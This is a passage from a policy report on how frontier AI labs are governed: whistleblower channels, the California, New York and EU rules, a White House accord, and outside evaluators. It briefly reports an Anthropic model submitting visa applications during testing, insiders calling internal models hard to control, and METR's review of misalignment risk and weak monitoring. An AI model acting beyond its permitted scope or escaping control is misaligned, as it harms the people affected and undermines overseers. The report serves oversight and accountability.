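OpenAI's channel covers a broader range of concerns, but Anthropic's keeps directors more reliably informed. An Anthropic employee who thinks that the executives made a dangerous decision without breaking any rule has no breach to report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises people inside AI companies, notes that Anthropic's document is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Other, unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Anthropic's scaling policy also doesn't promise that a director will receive reports about the chief executive. Those reports matter more for founder control than reports about the officer below him.

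In January 2026 AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. The new version at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But it offers no appeal and no direct route to the SSC, and AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from the lawyers and executives. AIWI also warned that, because employment is at will, the company's promise not to retaliate may add little legal protection beyond what the law already requires.

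AIWI cites research finding that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to a regulator, because most employees tell their employer first, and internal reports would precede most cases even if both routes were equally risky. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before reporting something serious is still sensible.

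A lab of sixty people can let any employee write directly to the independent director, and doesn't need a compliance department to do so. The director acknowledges each message within two days and can ask for documents without saying who complained. Anonymity is weak at that size because only three or four people may know the fact in question, so employees have to rely more on the promise not to retaliate.

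### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. (For its other duties, see "What laws and outside auditors require.") A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting certain concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident.

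If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard helps employees who can't get the chief executive's messages.

The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety lead qualifies, but a sales engineer who sees an alarming test result may not, and contractors generally don't. The act also applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That takes tens of millions of GPU-hours on typical chips, and the invented lab uses about half a million a quarter for research. Its safety lead would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but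 launching a risky model against the safety lead's advice usually isn't illegal.

Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and inform officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly promise the monthly updates or quarterly reports, though the company may provide them in practice. The policy does open the anonymous channel to everyone, not only to covered employees.

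Neither the act nor OpenAI's policy protects someone who shares secrets with an independent evaluator such as METR. OpenAI lets staff contact government authorities without telling the company first, but it treats unauthorised disclosure to other third parties as misconduct. An employee could therefore lose their job for sending an alarming result to the experts best able to interpret it, even though the law would protect them if they sent it to the attorney general.

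Federal law protects employees who report AI safety problems mainly when their reports also concern something else, such as fraud. Congress had not passed the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act when AIWI reviewed the law in January 2026. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, people who report securities violations to the SEC can receive 10–30% of the resulting penalties, as Luskin explains in *Reports of Internal Reporting at OpenAI Usher in Opportunity for Employees*. The Supreme Court has ruled that the act doesn't protect employees from retaliation if they report only inside the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect employees who internally report suspected fraud on shareholders at listed companies, and Anthropic has been listed since November. A safety researcher there might be protected for reporting that the company had misled investors about its safeguards, but probably not for reporting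 only that the safeguards were too weak.

European rules are broader in some ways. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, they also cover contractors, job applicants, former employees and shareholders. They can protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. But they apply to reports about possible breaches of EU law, so a lawful but dangerous decision may again fall outside them.

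### When staff act together

Four hundred dissenters are harder to dismiss than one. In July 2026, employees of several leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. It has 1,171 signers. According to the letter from the three dismissed researchers, 394 of them, about a third, are from OpenAI.

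The petition is weaker evidence of staff power over founders than those numbers suggest. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed its aims. It asks the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development, but doesn't commit any signer to stop work. Meta is a better example of independence. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that Meta's chief scientist signed the petition, while Mark Zuckerberg publicly argued against its approach on the day it appeared.

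Leading researchers can openly criticise their employers' decisions partly because they are so hard to replace. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, describes such criticism and pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A safety tester on an ordinary salary may know more about the model but has much less protection.

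By November the concern had moved from the industry's pace to particular models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

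OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when this was costly, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The second point bears on a proposal under debate for companies to keep their strongest models for their own use. If they did that, a veto covering only releases would never apply to the most dangerous models, and the safety lead's approval for internal use would matter most.

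The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean forty or a thousand. An independent director can get numbers by asking all technical staff, in an anonymous quarterly survey, whether they would release the lab's strongest model today and whether they would feel safe saying no to the chief executive. In a lab of sixty, this takes five minutes. If far fewer staff say they would feel safe after someone leaves the safety team, the director should find out why.

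Staff pressure can also work against safety oversight, as it did in 2023, when employees got Altman reinstated by threatening to resign en masse. At a lab where most employees expect the next launch to make them rich, the safety lead may have to delay it against the wishes of nearly all of them, and will then have to rely more on the protections in their contract than on colleagues' support.

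## What laws and outside auditors require

The law may support a safety lead who opposes a launch, even at a lab whose founder controls the board. How much it helps depends mostly on the lab's size. California and the European Union already have rules that affect large developers' internal decisions, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's governance duties apply only to large frontier developers.

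A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the company judges its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, how it uses outside assessors, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow the process.

According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. It doesn't require a company to give anyone a veto or spend a minimum amount on safety, so a company could comply by truthfully stating that its chief executive makes every release decision alone.

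SB 53 has more effect once a company has written a good rule, because a founder who breaks the published framework also breaks the law. CIO Dive puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. A company just over the law's revenue threshold takes in that much in about 18 hours. The two-week hold in the earlier example cost $4 million, so a single fine would cost less than waiting. The law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because it is hard to prove that anyone broke a vague promise.

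According to an analysis for the California Legislature, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including unreleased ones, normally every three months. The office can't order a lab to stop. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the missing passages included a warning.

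New York's RAISE Act now follows California's law closely, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Amendments signed in March 2026 adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped the outside audits in earlier drafts. The final version kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

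New York's rules could become stricter without another vote by lawmakers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules, and that large developers will help pay for the oversight.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places safety duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the provider's revenue. Providers can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's 2025 code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused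 to sign.

The code specifies who should do what in more detail than either American law. The Commission presumes that a company has assigned responsibility properly if a board committee or another independent body oversees the risks, and the executives who run research and products manage them. An executive who doesn't run those businesses must monitor the work, and somebody must assure the board that the process is adequate. A founder who leads research can therefore manage the risks but shouldn't also monitor them. This is close to the separation of management and control that Fama and Jensen described.

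The company's leaders must also make sure that the people with these jobs have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't set a percentage, but a safety lead whose team waits nine days for chips while other teams wait two could cite this rule in a complaint to the board.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, and fine any provider that refuses. Providers don't need the Commission's approval before launching a model.

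| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training run | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue test for the main governance duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Internal governance | Describe the company's own practices | Much as in California | Independent oversight and separate monitoring |
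| Assigned responsibility | No set roles | Much as in California | Oversight, management, monitoring and assurance |
| Resources for safety | No minimum | No minimum | Appropriate, but no set amount |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### A lab with one enormous model and no revenue

Suppose another lab of sixty people, based in California, has raised $600 million and has nothing to sell yet. It spends about $200 million of that on computing for a single training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The founder wants to use the model in-house for a year and then release it in America and Europe.

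In California the lab is a frontier developer, but not a large one, because it has no revenue. It must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its risk staff also have whistleblower protection. It doesn't need a framework, an account of its governance or quarterly reports on internal use. The act's civil fines apply only to large developers, so the lab faces little penalty for neglecting its duties.

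New York would treat the lab similarly if the lab developed, deployed or operated the model there. The original RAISE Act would have been stricter because it had no revenue test. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState, and this model exceeds both figures.

The EU's AI Act would require the most of the lab. The model is twenty times over the threshold, so the lab would have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. If it followed the code, a concession for small companies would let it make one director responsible for oversight instead of a committee. But the Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so during the year of internal use, hardly any of these rules would affect who inside the lab could overrule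 the founder.

The American revenue test also takes effect with a delay. If the lab released the model and earned $2 billion in 2027, it would become a large developer only on 1 January 2028. If a big technology company took control of the lab, the parent's revenue would also count, and the lab could become a large developer without selling anything.

The software lab that launched on a Thursday is far below even the European threshold, so none of these governance rules would have applied to its chief executive's override.

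### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an independent outsider assess them, and have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

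The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the White House. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they promised to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the December plans must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and ways to stop models from reaching computer systems unexpectedly. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

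The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding", and the task force in charge has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). A company that lied about its compliance could still face claims under ordinary laws against deceiving customers or investors. In October the task force told AI companies to report and immediately correct rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

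*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta, came up with the accord and circulated the draft. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where companies agreed to it, but they didn't sign. Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence and Magic didn't sign either, so the accord leaves out many of the young labs where founders have the most control.

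Even at the companies that signed, a founder who elects the directors can influence who sits on the "independent" committee. The auditor's independence depends on who hires it. At companies listed in the United States, a committee of independent directors must appoint the financial auditor, rather than the chief executive. A lab should give its board committee the same power over the safety auditor, including the power to set the fee and end the contract.

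### Access for outside evaluators

An auditor who sees only what executives hand over can't tell what the executives left out. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details needed work.

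With that access, an evaluator could find out that a tester had asked for three weeks of testing and got one, or that a manager had talked someone out of an objection. Outsiders rarely learn such things. But the evaluator still couldn't stop a launch, and a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it.

METR published two assessments of Anthropic's July risk report, in October and November, drawing on material left out of the public version. That is valuable, but an unredacted report gives outsiders much less than an employee's standing access. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed called publicly on the company to keep its promise of continuing access. The auditors due by 31 December could fulfil that promise or be a lesser substitute for it. A director can find out by asking which evaluator has access, since when, to which systems, and who can revoke it.

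### What METR could establish

In its October review, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

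Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have learned this from the public report. The review therefore tested Anthropic's reasoning as well as its conclusion, and it identified a reason for the low risk that won't last. A lab whose models are safe mostly because they are weak needs a new safety argument for each stronger model.

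Anthropic released its next flagship models on 9 November, twenty days after the review. METR had no power to delay them, and its findings were about models from July. METR might not have wanted a delay, since it thought the current risk was low. But even if the review had been much harsher, a founder who disagreed with it could still have released the models on 9 November. A board can give a review more influence by requiring the chief executive to answer each criticism in writing before the next release.

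### When a government can block a model

In June 2026 the American government used export controls to make Anthropic remove its Fable and Mythos models from public access, a step that the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls unprecedented. The founders' votes and the company's release rules made no difference. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare. Export controls were not designed for judging whether a model is safe. The administration has kept its later framework for testing models secret, so founders can't prepare for the tests and safety leads can't cite them in arguments.

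Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would create a clearer power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026, when Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards.
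- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker bill than the MONITOR Act, which would keep a model off the market until officials approved it. Under the version of Anthropic's bill that leaked in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported. Officials who know less about a model than its developer would find it much harder to win that case than to withhold approval.

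### What investors and customers can demand

Contracts can bind labs that are too small for these laws. A joint safety board with OpenAI gave Microsoft, an investor and major customer, a say in release decisions, but Microsoft bypassed the board when testing GPT-4 in India. The safety board that DeepMind's founders obtained from Google reportedly met once. Both cases suggest that a contract should specify what happens if the stronger party ignores the safety terms.

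Financial terms can also discourage caution. Google's right to tie some of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets might do this. An investor that wants a lab to be free to wait should automatically extend the deadlines for such targets during a safety hold. It can also split its investment into two payments and make the second only after an observer confirms that the lab has passed a practice hold.

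Customers have less influence over a lab's governance, but they can read its disclosures before they buy. An academic quoted by CIO Dive expects businesses to scrutinise what large developers publish under SB 53. A customer of a small lab can ask for a contract that guarantees the same information, prompt notice of incidents and the right to end it without penalty if the lab launches during a hold.

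The customer waiting on the software lab could have helped by agreeing that a safety delay of up to four weeks wouldn't count as late delivery. The chief executive would have had one less reason to launch on Thursday. The customer loses little under such a term if it can keep using the old model in the meantime.

### Whether outside rules favour large labs

Founders of small labs often object that regulation protects the leading companies. Suppose complying with a new law costs $2 million a year in lawyers, testers and paperwork. That is 5% of the software lab's $40 million budget, but only 0.02% of a $10 billion budget at a large company. Large companies can also shape the rules, as Zuckerberg did with the accord and Anthropic tried to do with its bill.

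Existing laws largely avoid burdening small companies with compliance costs by exempting them. For a lab that has already spent $200 million training one enormous model in a single run, a requirement that costs $2 million to meet would add 1% to the cost. A small lab could also use one document for several regulators, as OpenAI does with its framework for California and Europe.

If anything, the American exemptions go too far, because a model's danger depends on what it can do rather than on its developer's revenue last year. Lawmakers could keep the lighter paperwork for small labs but require every frontier developer to name who decides on a release, give someone other than the founder the power to stop it, and report dangerous internal incidents. A lab with sixty employees could meet these requirements without a compliance department.

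The objection is more convincing against requiring approval before release. A large company can sell its older models while it waits three months for an answer, but a start-up with one product may run out of money. The regulator would therefore need a fixed deadline and enough staff to meet it, and small labs should get their tests free.
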